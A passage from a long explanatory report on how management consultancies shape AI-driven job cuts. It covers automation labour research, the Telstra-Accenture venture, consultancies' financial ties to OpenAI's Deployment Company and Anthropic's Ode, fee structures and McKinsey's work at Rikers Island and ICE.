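Companies' spending on computers caused no such losses. It isn't obvious whether AI is more like computers or the Dutch automation projects. Buying staff a chat assistant is similar to buying them computers, since they use the tool as they see fit. A model that reads claims and updates the insurer's database is much more like the Dutch projects.

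Bessen and colleagues also compared their results with research on mass layoffs and found that automation displaced far fewer people, and more gradually. Most Dutch projects were therefore milder than the insurer's plan, which removes 30% of a department. If the insurer waits for people to leave, its handlers could fare about as the Dutch workers did on average. If it dismisses all 60 at once, research on mass layoffs is probably the better guide.

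*Firm-Level Automation* (2020) found that Dutch companies that automate grow faster than those that don't, but that their hiring slows markedly around the time when they automate. Companies that add staff while adopting AI might likewise have added more without it.

### Winners, losers and the companies next door

Automation can help some workers at a company while it harms others. Acemoglu and co-authors (2025) studied Dutch companies that installed robots between 2009 and 2020. Blue-collar workers with routine or replaceable tasks earned less and were less likely to be employed afterwards, while colleagues whose work the robots did not take over benefited. If AI works the same way, the insurer's fraud specialists might benefit from a project in which claims handlers lose their jobs.

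About half of these effects came from differences between the workers rather than from the robots. Companies that adopt robots already hire people with greater earning potential, especially for jobs that robots don't affect. The same could be true of companies that hire consultants, which is another reason to be careful with the Belgian wage figure.

Robots also reduced employment at competing companies. This supports the defenders' claim that an employer who refuses to automate may lose jobs anyway. It also means that a consultancy's advice can lead to job losses at companies that never hired it, for example if the insurer cuts its prices and takes customers from a rival. A study that compares the client with such rivals will make the client's employment record look better than it should.

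In the United States, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of what people do at work, separating inventions that save labour from those that augment it by helping people do their jobs. Workers exposed to labour-saving inventions later had lower earnings growth and lost their jobs more often, whatever their age or pay. Labour-augmenting inventions also predicted losses, mainly for older or highly paid workers. A new tool can make a job easier but reduce the value of experience in doing it the old way. So even if AI mostly assists people, as consulting firms say it will, experienced workers such as senior claims handlers may still be worse off.

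### How far this applies to AI

All of this research concerns robots and other technology from before companies widely used generative AI. The main lesson that seems likely to carry over is that losses can be concentrated even when a company or the economy does well overall.

AI may harm different workers, however. The Dutch losses were worst for older workers, while some early research on AI, mentioned above, finds stronger effects on people at the start of their careers. Both could happen at the same insurer, which may stop hiring trainees because a model handles simple claims and later dismiss experienced handlers when the model can handle difficult ones. A study that follows existing staff, as Bessen and colleagues' does, would miss the trainees who were never hired.

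AI could also spread faster than earlier automation, because a company doesn't have to build a production line to use it. When many employers cut the same kind of job within a year or two, the dismissed workers compete for the remaining vacancies. The Dutch workers lost income mainly through time out of work, so a dismissed claims handler could lose far more if every insurer is cutting the same job than if only one is.

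### Telstra and Accenture

Few studies of individual companies come close to documenting the consultancy's role, the AI system and the job cuts together, because employers seldom say which system took over which task. Telstra's AI venture with Accenture is one of the better-documented examples.

Telstra and Accenture announced their AI joint venture, valued at A$700 million, in January 2025. Both supplied staff and money, and Accenture holds the majority stake, as TelecomTV's *Telstra to form AI joint venture with Accenture* reports. Accenture therefore has a much larger role than an adviser who only writes a report. Telstra wanted to speed up its plans for data and AI and to buy from fewer suppliers. Fortune (2025) describes the arrangement as a way to avoid the slowness of ordinary corporate structures.

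The venture later proposed removing 209 roles. According to Capital Brief's *Telstra to axe 209 roles from AI joint venture with Accenture*, it planned to eliminate some and move others to its team in India, but did not say how many of each. The affected people worked for the data and AI venture itself, so they were closer to the engineers who build AI systems than to the customer service staff people usually imagine AI replacing. HR Leader reports that the venture said it would help them find other jobs at Telstra or Accenture where possible, or offer redundancy benefits and a career transition programme.

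A spokesperson said, "We are not proposing that any roles be replaced by AI today," but the venture expected to use AI later to simplify Telstra's tools. It also listed the retirement of old computer platforms among its achievements. Retiring a platform can remove jobs without any AI, because nobody has to maintain it anymore.

Telstra had also proposed 2,800 job cuts in 2024, mostly in the division that serves business customers, and in August 2025 it said it would sell the Indian firm Infosys 75% of a technology services group with about 650 specialists, according to Information Age. Telstra might have cut some of the 209 roles whichever consultancy it had chosen.

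A related case emerged in 2026 at Telstra International, which has more than 3,000 employees. Information Age reports that management proposed job cuts and a larger role for Accenture, and told staff this was "not traditional outsourcing". Affected staff would again have the chance to move to Telstra or Accenture. The business was pushing to use more AI at the time, but that doesn't show that a particular system can do the work of the people who leave.

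The Telstra cases therefore document the consultancy and the planned cuts, but not an AI system that replaced anyone. They are weak evidence that AI displaced workers, though they do show how hard such displacement is to identify. Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, told a conference in December 2025 that a company's data and AI strategy "is not a separate strategy, it is the business strategy". If that is right, even managers may struggle to say which cuts AI caused. The test suggested for Qantas would also help here, if Telstra published who does the work of the 209 roles a year later.

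### A study that could isolate the effect of AI advice

Researchers would need to compare companies that use AI with a consultancy, companies that use it without one, and companies that don't use AI. The invented figures below illustrate how staff numbers might change over four years.

| | No consultancy | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI project | −1% | −3% |
| AI project | −6% | −10% |

Among companies with an AI project, those that hired a consultancy cut an extra 4% of their staff compared with those that did not. Among companies without an AI project, the difference was 2%. This suggests that consultancies have a larger effect on jobs when they advise on AI. But the comparison does not account for companies that started an AI project only because a consultant persuaded them to. To include them, the researchers would also have to compare all the companies that received advice with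 similar ones that did not, whether or not they went on to start an AI project.

It is hard to find companies similar to those that hire consultants. Bijnens and colleagues suggest looking at businesses that a consultancy turned away for reasons unrelated to their prospects. In their survey, half the consultants cited conflicts of interest, such as already working for a competitor, as a reason for refusing a client. An insurer rejected for this reason might closely resemble one that was accepted. However, nobody collects records of these refusals, and a rejected insurer can still hire another consultancy.

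A large employer could run a cleaner test itself. An insurer with 40 regional claims offices could install the same AI model in all of them, then randomly assign 20 to work with consultants and 20 to rely on its own managers. Before the assignment, each office would tell an outside researcher how many people it expected to employ in two years. If the offices with consultants then cut more jobs than the others, the advice caused the extra cuts. If both groups cut about as many as they had planned, the consultants mostly served to justify cuts already planned.

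To get results that apply beyond one employer, researchers would need tax records like Belgium's that cover the Big Four, systems integrators and AI suppliers that send their own engineers. They would need to link these to employment records like those in the Netherlands, and count agency workers, overseas staff and vacancies that employers never fill. They would also need many more client companies. To tell a 2.4% fall in employment from no change, they would have to roughly halve the Belgian study's standard error, which takes almost four times as many companies, or about 1,100. Only 918 Belgian companies hired any of the ten consultancies in 22 years, so several countries would have to pool their records.

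## Does the adviser's income distort the advice?

Outsiders can't tell from staff numbers why a consultant recommended a cut. An impartial adviser and one who wanted a larger fee might both tell the insurer to cut 60 posts. Their advice would differ only when the honest recommendation would earn a smaller fee, and outsiders almost never see what consultants advise in those cases.

A conflict of interest exists when an adviser gains more from one recommendation than from another, regardless of which is better for the client. Even an honest adviser can have one, because people easily come to believe in a plan that pays them well. A conflict doesn't prove that the plan is wrong. Michael Forsythe, a New York Times reporter who investigated McKinsey, said in Michigan Public's *How McKinsey cashed in by consulting for both companies and their regulators* that the firm has thousands of partners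 who earn millions of dollars a year and has to keep finding work to pay them.

### Advisers who also install

Suppose the insurer's consultancy charges $1.2 million for its diagnosis. If it finds that the claims department should stay as it is, it earns nothing more. If it recommends a model and wins the installation, it can charge another $2 million to build the system and $600,000 a year to run it. Its fees over three years would then total $5 million, about four times the fee for the diagnosis alone, although some of the money would go to the AI supplier.

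The gap can be wider at a systems integrator. Strategy and transformation work made up 8% of Capgemini's revenue in 2025, according to its *Interim Financial Report* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from building and running clients' technology and operations. Most clients probably came for the technology in the first place, but a strategy team in such a firm knows that the firm earns far more from the work its advice can lead to than from the advice itself.

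Strategy firms now have the same incentive. McKinsey says its partnership with OpenAI covers everything from identifying promising uses of AI to building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks themselves) and redesigning work around them. It wants to get from choosing a project to a working system "in weeks, not months". That speed helps a client with a good project, but it leaves less time to ask a second firm whether the project is worth doing.

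Consultancies reply that the people who write a plan should have to make it work. They have a good point, because a team that leaves after presenting its plan can promise savings that nobody could deliver. The insurer could instead hire one firm for the diagnosis, on condition that it doesn't bid for the installation. The second firm would need time to learn what the first already knew. If that took three weeks at $100,000 a week, the insurer would pay an extra $300,000 to get a diagnosis from a firm with nothing to gain from the answer, which seems cheap next to a $2 million system and 60 jobs.

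### Supplier partnerships

In February 2026 OpenAI formed Frontier Alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026). The alliances help companies adopt Frontier, OpenAI's platform for agents that work across a company's software. OpenAI then put $150 million into a wider partner network, in which BCG, Bain and Accenture help sell and install its products, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic committed an initial $100 million to its own network, according to CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*.

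OpenAI's partners rise through its three tiers partly by selling more, so recommending OpenAI to a client can improve a consultancy's standing with the company. A consultancy also has reason to recommend the products its staff are trained on. Suppose it has 400 engineers certified on OpenAI's products and 40 on a competitor's. If it recommends the competitor to several large clients at once, it runs out of qualified people while hundreds of OpenAI-certified engineers wait for work. The consultants will prefer OpenAI without being told to, because they will sincerely think the product they know best is the safer choice.

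McKinsey responds that it has an "open ecosystem" and works with many technology providers. CGI, a Canadian integrator, partners with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI lead for the UK and Australia, Russell Goodenough, told CRN that firms like CGI help clients avoid becoming dependent on one supplier.

A consultancy with several AI partners has less reason to favour one supplier, but it still isn't neutral about whether a client should buy AI at all, because all the partners sell it. If the insurer's customers are really complaining about slow bank transfers, a consultancy with ten AI partners is no more likely to notice than one with a single partner.

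### The OpenAI Deployment Company

Owning part of a supplier ties a consultancy to it more closely than a partnership does. OpenAI launched its Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested, as did Bain Capital, a separate business from Bain & Company. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and keeps control. The investors valued it at $10 billion before their investment, or about $14 billion afterwards.

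OpenAI also promised investors a minimum return, which it did not mention in its launch announcement. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) reported that backers can leave after five years with a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI, in exchange for a cap on their profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company*, citing Reuters, describes 17.5% a year. A total gain of 17.5% over five years would turn $100 million into $117.5 million, a return of about 3.3% a year, while 17.5% compounded annually would turn it into $224 million. The annual version is more plausible, since 3.3% a year would be a poor reward for giving up the chance of a large profit.

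It isn't clear whether the three consultancies have this guarantee. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* says "investors" get it, which would include them, while The Next Web mentions only the private equity backers. Bain & Company (2026) and Capgemini (2026) each announced their investment, but neither gave its size, mentioned a guarantee or said what it would tell clients about the investment. Clients can therefore learn from those announcements that their adviser owns part of the Deployment Company, but not how much the adviser stands to gain.

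The share probably has little influence on any single recommendation. Suppose a consultancy owns 0.5% of the Deployment Company, worth about $70 million, and sends it a $10 million project that makes a 20% profit. The consultancy's share of that profit is $10,000, which no partner would risk a client for. A guarantee and a cap on the investor's return would weaken the incentive further, because an extra sale would not change that return when profits are very low or very high. However, the guarantee depends on OpenAI's ability to pay it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* put OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. A consultancy with the guarantee would therefore have some reason to care about OpenAI's overall finances.

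The business that comes with the investment is worth more. Bain's private equity clients, and the companies those clients own, get priority access to joint projects with the Deployment Company. Capgemini expects closer access to OpenAI's research and "a greater share" of the market for AI projects. Axios suggests a generous reading, that the consultancies will learn what OpenAI is planning and pass it on to clients, and a cynical one, that OpenAI persuaded them to pay for their own replacement. TechInformed also notes that the consultancies are funding a company built to do work they already sell.

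On the cynical reading, a consultancy might prefer to do an installation itself rather than pass it to the Deployment Company, because the full fee would be worth far more to it than half a percent of the profit. Its fees and its profit share would then give it conflicting incentives about who does the work, but either installer would usually use OpenAI's model.

Axios also reported that shareholders in the Deployment Company can't invest in Anthropic's equivalent, although Goldman Sachs has invested in both. If the restriction covers consultancies, McKinsey can still work with Anthropic but can't balance its stake in the Deployment Company with one in Anthropic's equivalent.

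### When the client's owner is also an investor

The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners own or back more than 2,000 businesses. The Next Web calls these businesses a "captive" sales channel, because a private equity firm that invests in the Deployment Company gains when its companies buy OpenAI's products. Bain is also using OpenAI's technology to help private equity clients examine companies before buying them. Bain could estimate how much AI would save at a company, help a fund decide to buy it on that basis, and then work with the Deployment Company to achieve those savings.

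If such a fund owned the insurer, it would choose its board, own part of the AI supplier and perhaps pay the consultancy. The insurer's managers would find it harder to turn the project down, which undermines the defence that the client decides.

But a fund has a good reason not to force bad software on its own companies. Suppose it owns all of the insurer and 5% of the Deployment Company. If the insurer wastes $2 million on a system that doesn't work, the fund loses $2 million and gets back only 5% of the Deployment Company's profit on the sale. The fund's owners and the insurer's handlers are more likely to disagree about a system that works. Bain & Company lists "intelligent automation" and cost reduction among the aims of the joint projects, along with faster product development and better customer service.

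The overlap between investors and customers also affects the success stories. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building an AI tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested a new design, in which some agents check the work of others. 赵 reports that accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. This is a useful result, and BBVA has good reason to want an accurate tool. But BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it praises the work as an investor as well as a customer.

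### Ode and payment by results

Anthropic's venture began operating as Ode in July 2026. Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the private equity firms behind Ode, says the venture grew out of a small AI services firm called Fractional AI and helps clients adopt Anthropic's technology "with a focus on outcomes".

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Initial funding | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
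| Control | OpenAI owns the majority | Anthropic has a minority stake, on a par with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman |
| Consultancies among the named investors | Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey | None |
| Firm that supplied the first engineers | Tomoro | Fractional AI |

Ode has the same basic conflict as the Deployment Company, because it exists partly to sell one supplier's model. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, Hornstein describes Ode's first acquisition since the launch as an attempt to boost Claude's growth among businesses.

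Ode wants more clients to pay based on results. So far, fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses and most pay a fixed fee, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Information. Every client Blackstone owns pays a fixed fee. Some Ode executives had proposed investing in clients directly, but Blackstone's staff rejected the idea and preferred bonuses.

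Ode negotiates the measure, the starting figure and the target after the client has signed and an exploratory phase has produced some data. This reduces guesswork, but by then Ode's engineers will have a good idea of how much the model can do. The client may not, and could agree to a target that Ode knows it will easily reach.

The bonuses usually depend on a division's EBITDA, which is its profit before interest, tax, and the gradual write-off of equipment and software. A dollar saved on wages raises EBITDA by a dollar, as does a dollar of extra profit from new customers, so the measure doesn't in itself favour job cuts. But it makes automation look cheaper when accounting rules let a company spread the cost of building a system over several years, because EBITDA then excludes that cost but includes the savings on wages.

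A bonus tied to one division's EBITDA gives the adviser no financial reason to oppose moving workers elsewhere in the company. If 60 claims handlers move to the insurer's sales department, the claims division's EBITDA rises by as much as if the insurer had dismissed them, so the adviser earns the same either way. A bonus tied to the whole company's EBITDA would reward the adviser for a move only if the handlers filled vacancies or brought in enough business to cover their pay.

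Some results have little to do with headcount. Ode built an agent for the software company LogicGate that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. Hyde, a competitor of Ode, ties nearly half its contract revenue to results such as car sales. OpenAI lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. That pricing is closer to paying for displacement, since the supplier earns more with each request that no employee handles. How a completed task is defined also matters, because a customer who gives up can look the same in the records as one who got an answer.

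### A fee that rises with job cuts

A hypothetical company has 1,000 support staff, each paid $60,000 a year. A new AI system frees up the equivalent of 400 of them, and the adviser receives 20% of the first year's wage savings. If the company cuts 400 posts, it saves $24 million and the adviser earns $4.8 million. If it cuts 100 posts and gives 300 people new work, such as calling customers who are about to leave, it saves $6 million and the adviser earns $1.2 million.

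The second plan may be better for the company. If each of the 300 people does new work worth $80,000 a year, they bring in $24 million. With the $6 million in wage savings, the company gains $30 million, compared with $24 million from cutting 400 posts. An adviser who recommends the second plan gives up $3.6 million.

A fixed fee narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because redeploying people takes more of the adviser's time. Suppose the first plan takes 20 weeks, the redeployment plan takes 40, and each week costs the consultancy $60,000 in salaries and expenses. The redeployment plan would then cost the consultancy $1.2 million more to deliver.

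| How the adviser charges | Cut 400 posts: fee (profit) | Cut 100 and redeploy 300: fee (profit) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of first-year wage savings | $4.8 million ($3.6 million) | $1.2 million (loss of $1.2 million) |
| Fixed fee of $3 million | $3 million ($1.8 million) | $3 million ($0.6 million) |
| $100,000 a week | $2 million ($0.8 million) | $4 million ($1.6 million) |

An adviser paid by the week earns more by helping staff move to new roles. Clients dislike this older way of charging because it rewards slow work, but in this case it would be the best one for the staff. It would also reward a consultancy for stretching a 20-week retraining programme to 40 weeks.

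The contract's definition of a saving matters as much as the percentage. If the 300 people fill vacancies that the company would otherwise have filled from outside, its wage bill is as low as if it had dismissed them, and under a carefully written contract the adviser would earn $4.8 million for either plan. Under a contract that counts only abolished posts, the adviser would still earn $1.2 million for the plan that redeploys them.

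A one-year measure also leaves the client with the risk that the AI underperforms. If the client cuts 400 posts and has to refill 150 of them in the second year, it will have paid the adviser $1.8 million for savings that didn't last. The client could hold back part of the fee until the third year. Consultancies would probably ask for more money in return, because they would wait longer to be paid and bear the risk that the client's managers run the system badly.

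Outcome-based fees have a clear advantage over the alternatives because the consultancy loses money if it oversells a system that saves nothing. This protects the client from exaggerated promises, but it gives staff less protection from being displaced by a system that works.

### Consultants who lose from AI

AI can also reduce a consultancy's income, which gives the firm a reason to recommend less automation, or at least to keep its own work labour-intensive. A firm that bills by the week earns less when its team uses AI to finish early. Companies are pressing Accenture and the Big Four for a share of the savings from AI, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026).

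Capgemini expects to spend about €700 million on restructuring its workforce in 2026 and 2027, which it attributes to weak demand in some markets and disruption caused by AI. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew by 8.8%, but its operating profit fell by 10% because of restructuring costs. Capgemini still presents AI as a major source of growth, and it may be right, but for now AI is also adding to its costs.

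For firms that run clients' operations, whether automation is profitable depends on the contract. Suppose an integrator supplies 50 people to do the insurer's accounts and charges $50,000 a year for each. If it automates half the work, it loses $1.25 million in annual revenue, so it may find reasons to wait. If the insurer instead pays a flat $2.5 million a year for the finished accounts, the integrator keeps the wages it saves and will want to automate quickly. The same firm could therefore sincerely give two clients opposite advice about whether the same software is ready.

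Because of these opposite incentives, consultants don't always gain from the largest possible job cuts. They gain from selling more consulting, and a complicated reorganisation that keeps most of the staff can pay them just as well as one that dismisses people.

### Forecasts that create demand

Consultancies publish research on AI that makes their services look necessary. When McKinsey announced its alliance with OpenAI, it cited its own survey, in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents and only 23% were expanding their use of one. It also said that organisations want help with change management, which it sells. TechInformed's account of the survey makes clear that the 62% includes the 23%, so 39% were experimenting but had not begun to expand their use. An executive could read these figures as a warning about falling behind or as a sign that most companies haven't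 yet found an agent worth expanding.

When Bain announced an investment in AI deployment, its head of digital practices, Chuck Whitten, predicted that the fastest and most effective adopters "will pull away from their competitors". He may well be correct, but Bain was unlikely to use that announcement to predict that companies could safely wait.

A consultancy also benefits from a high estimate of what AI can do, which persuades executives that they need a project, and a low estimate of how many people will suffer, which makes the project easier to defend. McKinsey's researchers have published both, estimating that 57% of working hours could in theory be automated and that 7% of employees would have to change occupation. The two figures measure different things and can both be right, so publishing them doesn't prove bias. But the 7% estimate also helps the firm, so a reader can't treat it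 as an admission against the firm's interest.

Some of the firms' research is inconvenient for partners trying to sell quick job cuts. McKinsey reported that far fewer companies had cut jobs because of AI than had expected to, and BCG warned employers against dismissing more people than the technology can replace. The firms also explain their research methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise the assumptions, which they usually don't do for advice to clients.

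### Rival clients, opioid makers and their regulator

Large consultancies openly work for competitors. According to Forsythe, McKinsey handles this with an internal firewall. Consultants who have advised General Motors can't advise Ford for some time afterwards, and the firm discourages staff from discussing clients even at lunch. But Forsythe said that he and his colleague Walt Bogdanich found many cases of consultants who worked for one company and also for another. For their book *When McKinsey Comes to Town* (2022), they had obtained hundreds of internal documents and interviewed more than 100 current and former employees.

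AI projects make firewalls harder to maintain, because suppliers want to learn from each installation. OpenAI says that the Deployment Company will help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take those lessons to more organisations. McKinsey promises a "tight feedback loop" between its clients' projects and OpenAI. An engineer can keep an insurer's files secret and still remember that the model handled two-thirds of its claims without help. That knowledge makes the engineer useful to the next insurer, so a perfect firewall would also stop consultancies from using much of the experience they advertise.

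The best-documented precedent for working on both sides is McKinsey's years of work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2013, when the drug's dangers were widely known and Purdue had already faced legal action over its marketing, McKinsey used the word "turbocharge" about sales in its material for the company. Its consultants helped Purdue identify the doctors most likely to prescribe large quantities and direct its sales force to them. They also worked on a version of the drug that was harder to abuse. In 2020 the firm apologised, saying it had not adequately acknowledged the epidemic or the terrible effects of opioid misuse.

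McKinsey was also advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. In April 2022 the oversight committee of the House of Representatives reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time. McKinsey replied that it had helped the agency with its organisation and technology and had not advised it on particular drugs. McKinsey also worked for the e-cigarette company Juul and began advising the FDA department that regulates vaping. Forsythe told Michigan Public that most reasonable people would see a problem in advising both the companies and their regulator.

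This record is strong evidence that a large consultancy will accept clients whose interests conflict, but weaker evidence that the FDA received worse advice. To show that, someone would have to find a recommendation that the consultants changed, or a warning they left out, because of Purdue. A consultant who knows how a regulator organises its inspections could also do harm by using that knowledge to advise a company the regulator inspects.

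The comparison with AI is closest in government. If a ministry hired McKinsey to write its rules for buying AI, it would be taking advice from a part-owner of an AI supplier. It might still get good rules, and a firm that installs AI will know things about it that civil servants don't. But the ministry would want to know about the stake before it signed the contract, and it wouldn't learn of the stake from a general promise about internal firewalls.

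### Installing AI and checking it

The Big Four have a conflict of their own because they both install AI and sell assurance, which is an independent opinion on whether something is as a company describes it. Their traditional assurance product is the financial audit, but they now offer similar checks on AI systems, for example for accuracy, security and fairness. Haranas reports that PwC belongs to OpenAI's partner network. PwC therefore earns money from the spread of systems that its assurance staff might examine.

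If PwC installs the insurer's claims model and another PwC team finds that it wrongly rejects one claim in twenty, that team embarrasses its colleagues and may lose the firm a client. Hiring a different firm to check the model removes the most obvious problem but leaves a smaller one. If EY does the checking, a harsh report could win its consultants the repair work. There are only four firms of that size, so EY and PwC will deal with each other again, and a gentle report might encourage PwC to be gentle in return.

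The firms have faced this conflict of interest in financial auditing for decades. Shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Arthur Andersen, once a fifth large firm, was earning more from it for consulting and other services than for auditing the company. Rules on auditors' independence became much stricter afterwards, and the firms separate their teams and check for conflicts before accepting work. Those rules protect people who rely on a company's accounts. A check on a claims model is a different service from an audit and has other readers, and it needs its own rules on who may do it.

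The claims handlers would learn little about their jobs from even a fully independent check. The checker could confirm that the model reads invoices correctly without determining whether the insurer needs 140 handlers or 170. To determine that, the checker would also have to examine the business case, including the assumption about how much time people will spend correcting the model.

### Whether anyone has caught the bias

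The evidence that income distorts advice on AI is circumstantial. Partnerships, stakes and fee contracts show that consultancies gain from certain recommendations, but not that any consultancy made a worse recommendation because of them. The Belgian tax records don't help, because they record payments but not the advice. Bijnens and colleagues could not compare clients who paid by results with those who paid a fixed fee.

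The consultants in their survey made revenue predictions that were far too optimistic, but nobody was paying them for those predictions, so they probably believed them. People who make a living from projects may overestimate what projects achieve. If so, requiring consultancies to disclose their interests would leave much of the problem in place, because the consultants would be passing on an honest mistake.

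But half of the consultants in the same survey cited conflicts of interest as a reason for turning down a client. So firms do act on some conflicts, at least when a competitor might object. Claims handlers aren't clients, so a consultancy has no comparable reason to refuse work that could displace them.

Researchers could test for bias by sending the same description of a company to many consultancies and asking each what it would recommend. If 16 out of 20 firms allied with OpenAI recommended its model, compared with 8 out of 20 firms without an alliance, the difference could reflect bias, but the allied firms may have joined because they already thought the model was better. Comparing what the same firms recommended before and after they became partners would be more convincing. Large buyers such as governments already have consultancies' earlier proposals, and could check whether Bain,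 Capgemini and McKinsey began to favour OpenAI more often after May 2026.

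## What insiders and investigative reporters have disclosed

Tax records show what a client paid a consultancy, but former employees and reporters who obtain internal documents can sometimes show what the consultancy advised and how its staff reacted. The fullest disclosures concern McKinsey, which tells its consultants that they have an "obligation to dissent" and promises that they won't have to work for clients they disagree with. If values and dissent restrain harmful work at any consultancy, they should do so at McKinsey.

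The best-known insider is Lovely, who worked on two McKinsey projects for public agencies between 2015 and 2017. Neither deployed AI or aimed to replace workers with software, but they show how a consultancy responds when its staff object to a project.

### Rikers Island

In 2014 New York City hired McKinsey to reduce violence at Rikers Island, its main jail complex. Lovely joined the project the next summer as a 21-year-old intern who had co-founded a prison reform group at college. About a dozen consultants watched footage of assaults on Kalief Browder, whom the city had held at Rikers for three years without trial for allegedly stealing a backpack. Lovely told the team he was ready to "crack some skulls", referring to the teenagers who had beaten Browder. A senior partner accused the team of having "gone native". The consultants had interviewed dozens of jail staff but, as far as Lovely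 remembers, no prisoners.

ProPublica's *New York City Paid McKinsey Millions to Stem Jail Violence*, which draws on 36 interviews and more than 10,000 pages of records, describes the same meeting. Its source for the meeting is an unnamed former consultant who may be Lovely, so the article may not be independent confirmation. McKinsey said its team did not recall the conversation. But ProPublica found that the consultants watched prisoners through Plexiglas from the guards' booths and planned their reforms without asking prisoners for their views. This supports Lovely's memory on that point.

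Lovely asked his team about ending cash bail, which he says would have cut the number of people passing through the jail by well over half. They told him this was "out of scope" because the firm didn't do policy. The answer was reasonable, since the jail's managers had no power to abolish bail, but it ruled out what may have been the most effective option before anyone had studied it.

McKinsey's work centred on an algorithm called the Housing Unit Balancer, which estimated how likely each prisoner was to be violent, then spread prisoners across housing units to reduce conflict. The city tested it in eight "Restart" units holding about 250 people. In the first few months, the higher-security Restart units had one violent incident, compared with 32 in ordinary units. However, jail officials had replaced prisoners they considered troublesome with calmer ones from a list McKinsey supplied. "We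 did that, so that wasn't news," the corrections commissioner, Joseph Ponte, later testified. McKinsey acknowledges that the earliest units excluded potentially unruly prisoners, to give the consultants time to refine their approach. It denies that its consultants knew of or joined in any attempt to skew the results.

City officials later told the public that violence in the Restart units was more than 70% lower than in similar units. Spreadsheet errors had inflated the violence figure for the similar units by 10% to 15%, but that would only have turned a true difference of about 66% into 70%. The choice of prisoners could have affected the result far more, because a unit filled with calm people would have little violence under any algorithm. By McKinsey's own measures, violence across the jails rose by nearly 50% after the firm arrived. At least five jail department employees argued against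 paying one of McKinsey's invoices because of the data problems, according to Corrections1, but the department paid the $973,941 and stood by the 70% figure.

An insurer that pilots a claims model on its easiest claims makes the same mistake, intentionally or not. ProPublica's records also support critics who think consultancies oversell technology. The city paid McKinsey $27.5 million in all, including $5.5 million for data analytics, although many cellblocks had no computer access. The city never used one of the products, an algorithm for predicting gang membership and violence.

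Three current and former jail officials told ProPublica that the mayor's aides also wanted McKinsey for political cover. The mayor's office denied this. Such testimony is valuable because a client's accounts don't show whether it hired consultants for political cover, but the testimony depends on the officials' memories of meetings years earlier.

### "Execution, not policy"

In January 2017 Lovely joined a McKinsey team at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. The team's goals included "Remove people faster". The new president, Donald Trump, soon ordered ICE to hire 10,000 more officers, and Lovely's job was to work out how.

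Many of Lovely's colleagues at McKinsey were as alarmed as he was. In February about 15 of them held a conference call with Richard Elder, the senior partner who managed the relationship with ICE. Elder said that many consultants had objected to working on Barack Obama's health insurance reform but had done it anyway. "The firm does execution, not policy," he told them. Lovely asked what would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis buy barbed wire for concentration camps. He recalls Elder muttering that McKinsey was a values-based organisation. Elder has not responded to requests for comment.

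The journalists Bogdanich and Forsythe quote the same phrase in their book on McKinsey, but Lovely was one of their sources, so the book may not independently confirm his account. Lovely says colleagues used the phrase often, and the other people on the call could contradict him.

Elder had a point, since a firm whose consultants worked only for governments they had voted for would lose its public clients at every election. But the distinction is hard to apply. Forsythe notes in Current Affairs' *Exposing the Secretive and Sinister Work of McKinsey & Co* that McKinsey defends its work in Saudi Arabia by saying the country would be worse off without it, which is a political argument.

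Documents confirm much of what Lovely says about the work. ProPublica reporters sued ICE and obtained 1,500 pages of documents for *How McKinsey Helped the Trump Administration Implement Its Immigration Policies*. A McKinsey slide deck from February 2017 proposed "super one-stop hiring", in which ICE would rent a gymnasium and recruit, screen and hire officers in a single day. The aim was to cut hiring time by 30% to 50%. Other consultants proposed that ICE spend less on food, medical care and supervision for detainees, though Lovely doesn't describe doing that work.

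McKinsey called ProPublica's article about its ICE contract false in an 800-word statement and paid Google to display the statement above the article in search results. ProPublica's *McKinsey Called Our Story About Its ICE Contract False. It's Not* answers the statement point by point.

| McKinsey's statement | What ProPublica had reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new administration did not redirect the work, whose scope dated from the Obama years | ICE redirected McKinsey towards hiring officers and cutting the cost of detention | Two McKinsey slides on hiring refer to Trump's executive order |
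| The team did not recommend worse food or healthcare | The team proposed *spending* less on both | McKinsey and ICE did not dispute the proposed spending cuts |
| The team never recommended lower detention standards | The team looked into lowering them, then gave up because it couldn't put a price on them | An ICE official's email, and two former officials |
| The work affected nobody's legal rights | Some ICE staff *worried* that it might | McKinsey did not dispute that they were worried |

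The slides settle the first dispute largely in ProPublica's favour. On the second and fourth, both sides could be right. McKinsey says it was looking for contractors who overcharged, and an agency can spend less on food by bargaining harder. According to the email in the third row, the consultants wanted to reduce standards "without sacrificing quality, safety and mission", which partly supports McKinsey too.

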